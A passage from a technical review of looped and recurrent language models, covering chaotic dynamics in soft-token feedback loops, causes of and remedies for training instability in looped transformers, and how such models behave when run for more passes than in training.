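To find L and b, one feeds in A alone and records the log-odds of A over B as the next token, then does the same with B alone. L, which Backour calls the coupling, is half the difference between these two numbers, and b is half their sum. With b = 0, the critical value is L = 2, where feeding in either token makes it about 7.4 times as likely as the other to come next. The token with the larger share comes to dominate when L is above 2, while all mixtures drift toward an even split when it is below 2. The example above has L = 4 at T = 1 and an effective L of 1 at T = 4. No setting in between preserves a mixture, since u slowly shrinks even at L = 2.

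Backour measured L along 50-step rollouts of 1,000 prompts in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, letting the context and the two competing tokens change as the text went on. L was mostly above 2 in both models, with b much smaller, so the loop usually amplifies the leading token. Dividing the measured couplings by a higher temperature switched the outcome from takeover to washout at about the predicted point. This last test checks the equation more than the models, because the program ran each model on the two pure tokens separately and blended the resulting logits itself.

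That blending was a deliberate simplification, and real models distort mixtures even before the softmax. Backour fed in a vector that was half one word and a quarter each of two others, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and asked for its color. The first word's color got an average probability of 99.5 percent, when a faithful answer would have given it 50 percent. A separate score is 1 if the internal state shifts in proportion to the mixture and 0 if it jumps at the halfway point. It fell from 0.63 for the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.13 for the one with 27 billion. Networks of the same shape with random weights scored between 0.61 and 0.82, so much of the distortion comes from training.

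These results fit with *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025). According to Backour, that paper found that the most likely token dominates Soft Thinking and produces a greedy feedback loop. This would help explain why Soft Thinking repeats itself without Cold Stop. Adjusting the temperature is unlikely to restore the lost options. Backour proves that keeping a mixture of K tokens unchanged can require up to K − 1 corrections that must be recomputed for each context. Backour did not measure how often that worst case arises, or test a model fully trained to reason with mixtures.

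Jones and Backour agree that near-ties amplify perturbations and dominant tokens suppress them. But Backour's equation with a constant positive L cannot produce chaos, since u moves in one direction until it settles. Jones proves something similar for a whole vocabulary. If the same matrix embeds and scores tokens, and the network passes its input through unchanged, each step lowers an energy function, which rules out cycles and chaos. Any chaos in Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore depends on the transformer between input and output, which a two-token model with linear logits leaves out.

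### Where the loop is chaotic

Jones varied two settings: the temperature and the strength of a steering vector added to the residual stream at every position in a middle layer. The main steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal states on eight philosophical sentences and on eight neutral ones. In the region Jones studied most closely, the added vector's length was 6 to 8 percent of a typical residual vector's.

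For each pair of settings, Jones discarded 300 steps and then followed two copies of the loop, initially a millionth apart, for another 300. Jones counted a loop as chaotic if the copies separated at an average rate above 0.001 per step and the state did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. In that region, 30 percent of a grid of 512 × 512 settings were chaotic by this test. Jones then ran 192 of these chaotic loops, picked at random, for 100,000 steps, and 143 never fell into a cycle, which suggests that about 22 percent of the settings in the grid stay chaotic.

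Jones chose the region after looking at wider scans, so the 30 percent rate is not typical. Across a broader range of settings, the same prompt gave 7 percent, and 19 different prompts gave between 6 and 15 percent. The philosophical content of the steering vector made little difference, since three random vectors of the same length produced slightly more chaos.

The wider sweep covered 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Fourteen were standard models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, and 11 of these were chaotic at some temperatures without steering. Chaos also occurred in the larger models. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than Qwen2.5-7B on all eight test prompts. With steering, 21 percent of the settings tested for Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but only six of 1,024 were for Qwen2.5-72B. The remaining model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, activates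 only a small part of its weights for each token, and its loop was stable where standard models from its family were chaotic.

In four long sweeps without steering, chaos occurred only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, and even within that range some temperatures produced stable cycles. The derivative explains why chaos should fade at low and high temperatures, but not the exact temperatures at which it does. Jones's guarantee that differences always shrink holds only above a temperature of at least 2,700, because it assumes the worst possible stretching at every step. In real orbits, the directions of greatest stretching do not line up from one step to the next, and they did not line up across the layers that Farid measured either. On one cycle of eight steps, each step could stretch differences in some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, yet every difference was smaller after the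 full cycle.

### Cycles, near-cycles and hidden chaos

In some ranges of settings, which Jones calls periodic windows, a cycle attracts nearby states. Taking the most probable token at each step turns the cycle into text. One window produces "is it" over and over, and another repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". At some settings both cycles are stable, and the starting vector determines which one appears. For one such pair, Jones proved that both cycles exist and attract nearby states, using interval arithmetic, which tracks every possible rounding error.

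The "is it" cycle disappears when the steering strength rises past a critical value, where the stable cycle meets an unstable one and both vanish. Just beyond that point, the loop still slows down near the place where the cycle was. Let u be the distance from it and ε the amount by which the steering exceeds the critical value. Each pass through the two tokens changes u to approximately

u + aε + bu²,

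and the number of passes needed to get through is at most about π/√(abε). Jones computed a and b from the network's derivatives. For ε = 0.000003, the formula for u predicts 144 passes, and the model took 144. For ε = 0.0001, both numbers were 14. In 48 tests at other critical points, with predictions fixed in advance, 42 came within one pass. So a loop can look stuck for nearly 300 steps and then leave without any random draw.

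The reverse can also happen. In the seven-token cycle mentioned earlier, the text repeated while the probabilities behind it varied chaotically. On one line of settings, 65 of 182 chaotic loops produced exactly repeating text for all 2,000 recorded steps. Someone reading only the most probable tokens of such a loop would wrongly conclude that it had settled.

Almost all the detailed work on cycles used the smallest model, with a fixed prompt, a one-vector window and an added steering vector. A longer window does not seem to reduce chaos. With a window of 8 or 16 soft tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, compared with one in three for a single token. AI agents wrote and ran the study's code under Jones's direction, and the code and records are public.

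### Rounding errors and answers

The batch test described at the start changed the text of most chaotic loops but few periodic ones. The states behind the text separated even more reliably, by more than 1 percent in 190 of the 192 chaotic loops, at roughly the step expected from their Lyapunov exponents. In three larger models, the states separated in all 68 chaotic loops but in only 1 of 68 periodic ones. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed as a control, the runs were identical to the last bit.

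These results are for 64-bit arithmetic. In BF16, which many deployed models use, nearly all loops separated within one or two steps, whether chaotic or periodic.

To test whether such differences change the answers, Jones ran Soft Thinking with a growing context. In Qwen2.5-7B, processing prompts in batches of 8 instead of 16 changed the answers to 21 percent of 256 GSM8K problems. When both runs received the same recorded soft tokens, only 6 percent changed, so most of the changes came through the feedback. But this set-up solved at most 30 percent of the problems. Ordinary greedy reasoning solved 89 percent, and only 2.3 percent of its answers changed.

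Three reasoning models, which solved 74 to 90 percent of the problems, allow a fairer comparison. These are the shares of answers that changed with the batch size:

| Model | Soft Thinking | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Soft feedback was therefore somewhat more sensitive to batch size in two models and no different in the third. With either method, nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model reached the limit of 1,536 reasoning steps or 256 answer tokens. On problems finished within both limits, changing the batch size altered 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with sampled tokens. When the first model was run on 128 problems with a limit of 4,096 steps and a stopping rule for Soft Thinking, sampled answers instead changed more often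 than soft ones, at 17.2 percent compared with 8.6 percent.

Jones also tested whether chaos in the one-vector loop predicts worse answers in ordinary generation. On 4,000 two-digit multiplications, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but those prompts were also harder. After an adjustment for difficulty that Jones had specified beforehand, accuracy was 0.15 points higher on the chaotic prompts, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

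## Repeating the same layers: why training becomes unstable and how it is stabilised

A looped model also repeats its layers during training, so an unstable loop can ruin the training run. At least two teams have lost large runs this way.

### A looped model with 3.5 billion parameters

In Geiping and colleagues' model, two opening layers, called the prelude, encode the prompt as e, and the two closing layers are called the coda. The repeated block of four layers between them holds about 1.5 billion of the model's 3.5 billion parameters. Because this block runs 32 times on average, training the model took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer on the same text.

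The number of passes is random during training, usually below the average and occasionally far above it, so that the model works at more than one depth. The training signal travels back through only the last eight passes, which saves memory and limits how much the signal can grow. Each pass multiplies the signal by the transpose of the block's Jacobian. If each multiplication made the signal 10 percent larger, it would be 21 times larger after 32 passes but only 2.1 times larger after eight.

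Most of the model's ability to solve hard problems comes from the repeated passes. After 800 billion tokens of training, it solved 35 to 42 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems with 32 passes, depending on the scoring rule, and none with a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 10 percent, while a model with the same parameters and no looping solved about 2 percent, though the looped model used far more computation.

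### Two failed runs

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard length. In the common pre-norm design, each layer normalizes the vector that attention or the feed-forward network f reads, but not the residual stream to which it adds the result:

x ← x + f(norm(x)).

The residual stream can therefore keep growing. The "sandwich" design normalizes it again after every addition:

x ← norm(x + f(norm(x))).

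Geiping and colleagues found that every normalization scheme worked in small models. Their first full-size run used the sandwich design, added e to the state, and had a peak learning rate (the step size for changes to the weights) of 0.0004. It soon stopped improving. Each pass made the states at different token positions more alike, until they were all the same and the model predicted the same next token at every position. Even a mild tendency of this kind is enough, because if each pass moved every state a tenth of the way toward their common average, only 3.4 percent of the original differences would remain after 32 passes.

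The second run used pre-norm, rescaled embeddings and a learned matrix that combined e with the state. The states became nearly identical again but recovered after about 150 training steps. But the resulting model predicted text as well with 1 pass as with 32, because it had learned not to use the incoming state.

The third run went back to the sandwich design, kept the learned matrix and cut the peak learning rate to 0.00004. It trained smoothly to the end. Because it changed both the normalization and the learning rate, it does not show which mattered more. Neither of the first two runs failed through runaway growth. In the first, the passes were stable but erased differences the model needed, and in the second, the feedback had no effect.

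### Growth from one pass to the next

Runaway growth does occur in other looped models. To explain it, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass through the block as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e).

The matrix A carries over the old state h(t), and B brings in the encoded prompt. R now stands only for what attention and the feed-forward networks add, not for the whole block.

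Earlier designs are special cases. If the block's input is h + e, its residual connections pass that sum through unchanged, so A and B are both the identity matrix. If a learned matrix combines h and e, the input is W₁h + W₂e. Then A is W₁, and nothing limits how large it can become during training.

Without R, the state after t passes is

h(t) = Aᵗ h(0) + (I + A + … + Aᵗ⁻¹) B e.

This is the vector version of the map h(t+1) = a h(t) + 1. If the spectral radius of A is above 1, almost every starting state grows exponentially. With a radius of 1.2, the state grows about 4.3-fold over 8 passes and 340-fold over 32. When A is the identity, the state gains another B e on each pass and grows linearly.

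Parcae, the design that Prairie and colleagues propose, makes A diagonal and computes each diagonal entry as

exp(−Δ exp(a)),

where a and the positive number Δ are learned. The formula comes from a differential equation in which the state decays at the rate exp(a), solved over a time step of length Δ. Because exp(a) is positive for every a, the entry always lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 0.5 and a = 0 it is 0.607, which leaves 1.8 percent of the starting state after eight passes. With the same Δ, a = 2 gives 0.025 and a = −4 gives 0.991. Training can therefore choose how long each part of the state persists, but it cannot make A amplify anything.

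In looped models without this constraint, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of at least 1, and the runs that converged stayed below it. Divergence could have raised the spectral radius rather than resulted from it, so constraining A is a better test. Prairie and colleagues trained three designs at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The pre-norm baseline converged only at the lowest rate, and a version with a normalized residual stream converged only at the lowest two. Parcae, which constrains A, converged at all five.

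They also turned an ordinary 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped one and added their changes one at a time. These are the losses on held-out text:

| Version | 1 pass | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer with no remedy | Training diverged | Training diverged | Training diverged |
| With A constrained | 8.99 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Also with a separate number of passes for each text | 3.38 | 3.01 | 2.98 |
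| Also with e normalized | 3.28 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Constraining A was enough to make training converge. The second change was to draw the random number of passes separately for each text, instead of once for all texts in a small batch. This gives a better estimate of the average loss that training is meant to minimize, and it mainly helped when the model ran fewer passes. In a 350-million-parameter model, it also removed sudden jumps in the loss while increasing training time by 1.8 percent.

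Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae with Geiping and colleagues' design at 100 and 350 million parameters, using the same data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better predictions. Parcae reduced perplexity from 14.23 to 13.59 in the smaller model. The largest reduction was 6.3 percent according to the abstract and 6.2 percent according to the results section. They tuned the training settings for the older design and reused them for Parcae, so extra tuning does not explain the gain.

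Parcae also beat ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same data, with a perplexity of 11.42 compared with 11.95 at 1.3 billion parameters, but it used more computation per token. When Prairie and colleagues held total computation fixed, looping gave mixed results at small budgets and better ones at the largest. At 140 million parameters, looping lowered the average benchmark score from 7.9 to 7.6 at the smallest budget and raised it from 15.0 to 16.2 at the largest.

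### What a bound on A leaves open

*Parcae* uses "spectral norm" and "spectral radius" interchangeably. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector in one step. It equals the spectral radius for a diagonal matrix, so Parcae's own guarantee still holds, but the two can differ for other matrices. The example matrix in the first section has a spectral radius of 0.5 and a spectral norm of about 10, although it shrinks every vector in the long run. The baseline's A is a full matrix, so a norm above 1 would not by itself explain why a run diverged.

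When R is included, stability near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian of the whole update, which is A plus the Jacobian of R, so A alone does not determine it. In one dimension, if A is 0.607 and R has a slope of 0.5, a small difference grows by a factor of 1.107 per pass, although A is well below 1. If A is 1.2 and the slope of R is −0.5, the factor is 0.7 and the fixed point is stable.

The constraint on A does give a weaker guarantee. In a pre-norm block with fixed weights, attention and the feed-forward networks receive only normalized vectors, so R can add at most some amount m to any entry of the state. If B e adds at most b and the entry of A is 0.607, that entry of the state cannot stay above (b + m)/(1 − 0.607), or about 2.5(b + m). In such a block, only A can make the state grow exponentially over many passes, which supports Prairie and colleagues' focus on it. But a bounded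 state can still oscillate or be chaotic, and m can increase as training changes the weights.

The bound also depends on e, which grew too large in the biggest model. Parcae models with 140, 370 and 770 million parameters trained without problems. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained well for about 150,000 steps, and then its state exploded while the spectral norms of A and B stayed low. Prairie and colleagues examined saved copies of the model and found that the state jumped on the first pass and stayed fairly steady for the next 23. A single prelude layer was producing a huge e. An analysis of the loop alone would have missed this, because that layer runs only once, before the loop. In the linear system, each entry of the state settles at the matching entry of B e divided by 1 minus that of A, so an oversized e leads to an oversized state however small A is. Normalizing e before it entered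 the loop fixed the run.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) works on the full Jacobian instead. Its method, STARS, adds a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral radius to the training loss and randomly varies the number of passes. The paper reports a 4.01 percent improvement in peak performance on GSM8K. The penalty discourages a large spectral radius at the states where the program computes it, but it cannot rule one out, whereas Parcae's formula for A can.

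### Why shared weights push in the same direction

If A is the identity, as in an ordinary residual stream, a pre-norm loop can grow no faster than linearly. Repeating the same weights tends to produce just that growth. Suppose that each of N passes adds a vector of length c, and that any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of q. The squared length of their sum is

c²(N + N(N − 1)q).

Independent layers add nearly unrelated vectors, so q is close to 0 and the sum has length c√N. If the added vectors are identical, q = 1 and the sum has length cN. Even weak similarity eventually makes the length grow linearly with N. For N = 64, the sum has length 8c with q = 0, 21.6c with q = 0.1, and 64c with q = 1.

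*Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these similarities in untrained transformers. The vectors added by 64 independent stacks of 12 layers were nearly perpendicular to one another. When a single stack ran 64 times, all the vectors it added were positively correlated.

Their theory starts from a linear network in which every pass adds cWx to the state x, where W is a random matrix. If the network is very wide and the state starts with length 1, its squared length after N passes is close to

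Σₘ C(N, m)² c²ᵐ with the same W on every pass, and

(1 + c²)ᴺ with a new W at every layer.

C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the N passes. With a shared W, every such choice contributes the same vector, Wᵐx, so the contributions add up directly and C(N, m) enters as a square. With independent matrices they point in unrelated directions. The formulas give these lengths:

| Weights and multiplier | After 8 passes | After 64 passes |
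|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, c = 1/√N | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Shared weights, c = 1/√N | 5.4 | 630 |
| Shared weights, c = 1/N | 1.48 | 1.51 |

The value of 630 is far more than linear growth would produce, because this network has no normalization and later passes amplify what earlier ones added. The multiplier 1/√N, which suits independent layers, is too large for shared ones.

Changes to the weights add up in the same way. Let the multiplier c be proportional to 1/Nᵘ and the learning rate to 1/Nᵛ. One training step changes what a single pass computes by an amount proportional to 1/Nᵛ. All N passes use the changed weights, and each scales its contribution by c, so the final state changes by roughly

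N · N⁻ᵘ · N⁻ᵛ = N^(1 − u − v).

For this to be the same size at every N, u and v must sum to 1. The state stays bounded before training only if u is at least 1, and v cannot be negative because the change on the first pass would then grow with N. The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, so the multiplier is 1/N and the learning rate does not depend on N. Wang and colleagues prove this for linear networks trained by plain gradient descent. For nonlinear networks and Adam, a standard training algorithm, they need further assumptions.

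For a stack of L distinct layers that runs N times, their recipe makes the multiplier proportional to 1/(N√L). Eight loops should therefore shrink the multiplier by a factor of 8, but treating them as extra depth would shrink it by only √8, about 2.8.

Loop-μP makes tuning easier because a learning rate chosen on a small model can be reused on larger ones. The rate that was best for the smallest model remained best for up to 8 loops and up to 384 executed layers. According to Wang and colleagues, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues had reduced the number of loops in an earlier looped model after its loss spiked, and chose a cautious learning rate because testing several was not feasible. Wang and colleagues also tried multipliers that did not depend on N or that shrank as 1/√N or 1/N^1.5. With each of these, the best learning rate shifted as N grew, and the lowest loss was higher than under Loop-μP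 at every loop count above one.

### Normalized states can still be sensitive

Normalizing the residual stream after each addition keeps the length of the state fixed, so the state itself cannot explode. A small change to the weights can still turn it in a very different direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, analyze this for layers of the form

x ← norm(αx + f(norm(x))).

The number α enlarges the old state relative to the new contribution, and β scales the initial weights inside f. With a large α and a small β, each contribution changes the state only slightly. DeepNorm, an older rule for very deep transformers without looping, sets α = (2D)^(1/4) and β = (8D)^(−1/4) for D layers.

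For a looped model, let D be the number of executed layers, which is the number of distinct layers K times the number of passes N. To a first approximation, a training step changes the output by at most a constant times

2D · κ · (β/α)².

The factor 2D counts the attention and feed-forward steps, and κ measures how closely the passes agree. Every pass contributes to the shared weight update, which then affects every pass. κ stays near 1 when the passes are unrelated and reaches N when they agree completely. Under DeepNorm, (β/α)² is 1/(4D), so the expression equals κ/2. This is 0.5 for unrelated passes and 3.5 for seven fully aligned ones, and the aligned value keeps rising with N. DeepLoop replaces both fourth roots with square roots, which keeps the expression at or below 1/(8K) however many passes the model makes.

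Li and colleagues trained looped models based on the small and medium versions of GPT-2, with 12 and 24 layers, on 50 billion tokens. The baseline was a pre-norm looped transformer with no special scaling. These are the final losses on held-out text:

| Passes | Small: baseline / DeepLoop | Medium: baseline / DeepLoop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.863 / 2.863 | 2.625 / 2.626 |
| 3 | 2.808 / 2.792 | 2.578 / 2.563 |
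| 5 | 2.791 / 2.768 | 2.564 / 2.544 |
| 7 | 2.770 / 2.751 | 2.556 / 2.528 |

As the theory predicts, DeepLoop makes no difference with a single pass and helps at every higher number of passes. The largest gain, 0.028, corresponds to 2.7 percent lower perplexity. But the baseline never diverged and kept improving with more passes, so in this test DeepLoop improved training that already worked. Each figure comes from one run, and the two designs differ in normalization as well as scaling. A separate test with three passes varied only the exponent, and training became stable near the predicted square root.

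Li and colleagues did not measure κ, and they describe full alignment as a worst case, so the square root may be more cautious than necessary. DeepLoop's scaling raised the accuracy of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped network for visual puzzles, from 36.5 to 39.75 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. This is better evidence against a chance result, because repeated runs varied by about half a point.

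### Combining the remedies

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Looping Beyond Twice* that developers who loop such models usually stop at two loops, because further loops improve the model little or make it worse. Their recipe, LOOM, multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.5/(N√L), which depends on the number of loops and layers in the same way as in Loop-μP.

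It also brings the input back at the start of every loop after the first. At loop t, the program replaces the state h with

(1 − g)h + g x, where g = 0.5/(t√L)

and x is the original token embedding. With ten layers, the embedding makes up 8 percent of the mixture at the second loop and 1.8 percent at the ninth. Since the weights 1 − g and g sum to one, this kind of input injection adds no growth of its own. If the layers contributed nothing, the state would remain exactly x, whereas plain addition would add another x at every loop.

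He and colleagues tested the two remedies separately in models with about 350 million parameters. The perplexity without looping was 20.07. With looping it was:

| Version | 3 loops | 6 loops | 9 loops | 12 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 23.75 | 1,312* | 1,313* | 1,528* |
| Input injection only | 42.76 | 803.6* | 780.6* | 864.2* |
| Scaling only | 23.80 | 23.40 | 33.89* | 42.15* |
| Full LOOM recipe | 18.27 | 15.35 | 14.80 | 14.86 |

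An asterisk marks a run whose loss spiked and never recovered. Scaling removed most of the damage but did not prevent spikes at nine loops, and in a 100-million-parameter model it failed at six loops. Loop-μP, by contrast, kept training stable at eight loops with scaling rules and no input injection. One possible reason for the difference is that a small change of state can send a token to different experts, which cannot happen in a model without a router. Another is that He and colleagues applied only the multiplier, while Loop-μP also adjusts several other training settings.

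The full recipe has parts besides scaling and input injection, so the table does not show that those two are enough together. Each loop has its own router, so that later loops do not keep using the same experts. LOOM also normalizes the experts' output and carries a running average of earlier attention outputs forward. In a nine-loop model after 5,000 training steps, removing the scaling raised perplexity from 18.6 to 24.6, removing the input injection raised it to 26.1, and removing the normalization raised it to 26.5. Removing the separate routers raised it only to 19.8, and removing the running average only to 19.3.

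Stability also depends on how far back the training signal travels. LOOM divides the loops into segments of three, computes a loss at the end of each segment and stops the signal at its boundary. When the signal passed through all nine loops, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, training spiked and ended at a perplexity of 81 instead of 14.8. Segments also give a nine-loop model three losses and three weight updates per batch, so some of its advantage over the model without looping may come from the extra updates. He and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 700-million-parameter models trained without segments and with nearly equal computation. Five loops gave the best perplexity, 16.54, compared with 18.36 without looping.

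### The sizes tested so far

| Remedy | Model size | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich normalization with a low learning rate (Geiping and colleagues) | 3.5 billion parameters | 32 on average |
| Constrained A and normalized e (Prairie and colleagues) | 100 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 8 on average in most models |
| Loop-μP (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 384 executed layers | Up to 8 |
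| DeepLoop (Li and colleagues) | GPT-2 small and medium | Up to 7 |
| LOOM (He and colleagues) | 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters | Up to 12 |

In the largest LOOM model, which activates about 0.63 billion of its 1.7 billion parameters for each token, nine loops reduced perplexity from 9.62 to 7.77, and twelve did slightly worse. These tests used different data, baselines and numbers of passes, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. Success in a small model is also weak evidence that a larger one will succeed. Geiping and colleagues' first two designs failed at a size where the researchers could no longer rely on their small-scale tests, and Prairie and colleagues' explosion appeared only at 1.3 billion parameters, late in a run that had looked healthy.

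## Running a looped model for more steps than it was trained on

A looped model can repeat its block far more times than it did in training. Developers hope to use the extra passes to apply more computation to hard questions without training a larger model. Stable training does not guarantee that this will work, because the training loss measures predictions only at the numbers of passes used in training. As the passes continue, the state may settle, cycle, drift or grow, and accuracy does not necessarily change in the same way.

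### Equilibrium models, overthinking and path independence

In 2019, Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun proposed the deep equilibrium model, which has a repeated block but no set number of passes. A root-finding algorithm looks for a fixed point of the block, and the model predicts from that state. Training needs only the derivatives at the fixed point, so the program doesn't have to store the states that led there.

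Root-finding can locate a fixed point much faster than repetition. Starting from zero, the map h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 1 takes 44 passes to come within 1 percent of its fixed point, 10. But the first three values, 0, 1 and 1.9, are enough to calculate that limit, because they show that each step is 0.9 times the one before. A transformer block is not linear, so a solver has to extrapolate several times. Root-finding can also find a fixed point that repetition would move away from. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead of 0.9, the first three values are 0, 1 and 2.1, and the same calculation gives a fixed point of −10, although repetition makes h grow without bound.

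Arpit Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied recurrent networks that run for more passes to solve harder problems than those they were trained on. They called the loss of accuracy from too many passes "overthinking", and gave their networks a copy of the input at every pass to prevent it.

In the same year, Cem Anil and colleagues argued that equilibrium models use extra computation better if they are path independent, meaning that they end in the same state wherever they start. The map with a = 0.9 is path independent because every start leads to 10. The two-token soft loop at temperature 1 is not, because starts of 0.01 and −0.01 led to opposite end states.

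### What four trained models do over 128 passes

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four trained models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems, each followed by its reference solution. The models included Huginn, from Geiping and colleagues; an existing Llama model that Sean McLeish and colleagues retrofitted with a loop; and Ouro, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained.

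| Model | Parameters | Layers in the repeated block | Passes in training | Input injection | State over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 on average | Yes | Approaches a fixed point |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Approaches a fixed point |
| Parcae | 770 million | 6 | 8 on average | Yes | Approaches a fixed point |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

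The researchers measured how far the state at each pass was from the state at pass 128. This distance is always zero at pass 128, even for a model that drifts, so the relevant result is how soon it falls. It fell within a few passes for three of the models, but Ouro's state was still changing late in the run.

Ouro's steps became small, but small steps don't guarantee convergence. For example, a state that moves in one direction by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on never settles. Its steps are below 0.008 by pass 128, yet it moves another 2.3 units between pass 128 and pass 1,280.

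In the three models that settle, the state still changes within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers. The first maps x to 0.5x + 4 and the second subtracts 2, so the whole block maps x to 0.5x + 2, which has a fixed point at 4. Once the loop has settled there, the state is 6 after the first layer and 4 after the second on every pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point, in which the state after each layer settles to its own value and the loop repeats the same cycle.

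They also prove that a layer's attention pattern can change between passes only in proportion to the change in its input. So as the states settle, each layer attends to nearly the same tokens on every pass. In the retrofitted Llama, the attention pattern stayed constant far beyond the number of passes used in training. In Ouro, it moved steadily away from the pattern learned in training.

Geiping and colleagues noticed that the states of some tokens in Huginn orbit instead of settling, or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found that this is rare, affecting about 0.02 percent of the tokens in the GSM8K test set. The share rose to 0.14 percent after a long system prompt describing a thoughtful assistant, but only to 0.05 percent after padding of the same length, so the prompt's content mattered as well as its length. These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers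 chose by looking at the trajectories.

### Why input injection helps

Ouro is the only one of the four without input injection, but it also differs in its normalization, block size and number of passes in training. To separate some of these factors, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer blocks with random weights, using the normalization schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models. No scheme was stable without input injection. With injection, most schemes reached fixed points, but Ouro's remained unstable.

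One of the unstable designs, the pre-norm block without injection, appeared to converge because the direction of its state soon stopped changing, but the state's length kept growing. If a state is 100 units long and a pass adds a vector of length 1, the state's direction can change by at most about 0.6 degrees, whichever way the added vector points. A test that measures only the angle between successive states would therefore wrongly indicate a fixed point.

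The linear part of the update partly explains why injection helps. In Prairie and colleagues' notation, the matrix A multiplies the old state at each step. In a pre-norm block without injection, A is the identity, so the linear part doesn't shrink the old state. With injection through a learned matrix, A starts as a random matrix. Under a standard initialization, its spectral radius in a wide network is about 0.82. Because this is below 1, the linear part at initialization makes the old state decay over repeated steps.

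After training, this value was below 1 in the models that Blayney and colleagues checked. It was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 in Huginn. These figures describe only the linear part of the loop, so they don't establish whether the whole loop is stable.

The figure means even less for Huginn. The linear analysis assumes that A times the old state reaches the next pass unchanged, with other terms added to it. Huginn's sandwich normalization rescales that sum, so how much of the old state survives also depends on the other terms. This means a small A does not explain why Huginn settles. Ouro normalizes its state after every pass, so the analysis does not apply to it either.

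### Accuracy beyond the trained number of passes

The best evidence that instability harms predictions comes from versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae that differ only in how much of the old state each pass keeps. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ, the fraction kept, and trained models with different values of ρ. They drew the number of training passes at random, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16, then tested the models on up to 128 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose once the model went beyond 16 passes. With ρ well below 1, perplexity stayed steady, so the extra passes neither harmed nor improved the predictions.

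The published models Ouro and Huginn fit this pattern. Blayney and colleagues cite results from the models' developers showing that, with more passes than in training, Ouro's performance fell, while Huginn's stayed the same or improved.

Parcae's gains also level off. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, tested it at three sizes and found that quality rose with each pass up to about the eighth, the average in training, and then stopped rising. Prairie and colleagues describe the loss after T passes by the curve

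L(T) = L∞ + Z·exp(−zT),

where L∞ is the loss that further passes approach and Z and z are fitted numbers. A converging loop would produce such a curve if the excess loss shrank in proportion to the distance from the fixed point. If each pass left 60 percent of that distance, only 1.7 percent of it would remain after eight passes. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, suggests that the spectral radius of the full Jacobian determines this rate, but presents the idea as a hypothesis, because the loss could combine several rates.

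If a looped model's state has settled by the twentieth pass, the model will give the same answer after two hundred. Convergence therefore prevents overthinking, but it also limits what the model can gain from more passes.

### Attractor Models

If the loop is heading for a fixed point anyway, a program can look for that point directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call their version of this idea an Attractor Model. It works as follows:

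1. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, computes a proposal y₀ for the output vector at each position.
2. A smaller attractor module G, with one or two layers, computes G(y, y₀) from the current vector y, starting at y = y₀. Because y₀ enters at every step, this is a form of input injection.
3. A solver uses the last few results to extrapolate toward a fixed point. It stops when the length of G(y, y₀) − y is less than a small fraction ε of the length of y, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.
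4. The model compares the final y with the token embeddings to get the logits.

In the language models, ε was between 0.00015 and 0.0003, and the maximum was 32 or 64 steps. Even when a step is small, the fixed point can be much further away. In the scalar map, the remaining distance is the size of the next step divided by 1 − a, which is ten times the step for a = 0.9 and a hundred times for a = 0.99. The rule therefore lets a slowly converging loop stop further from its fixed point.

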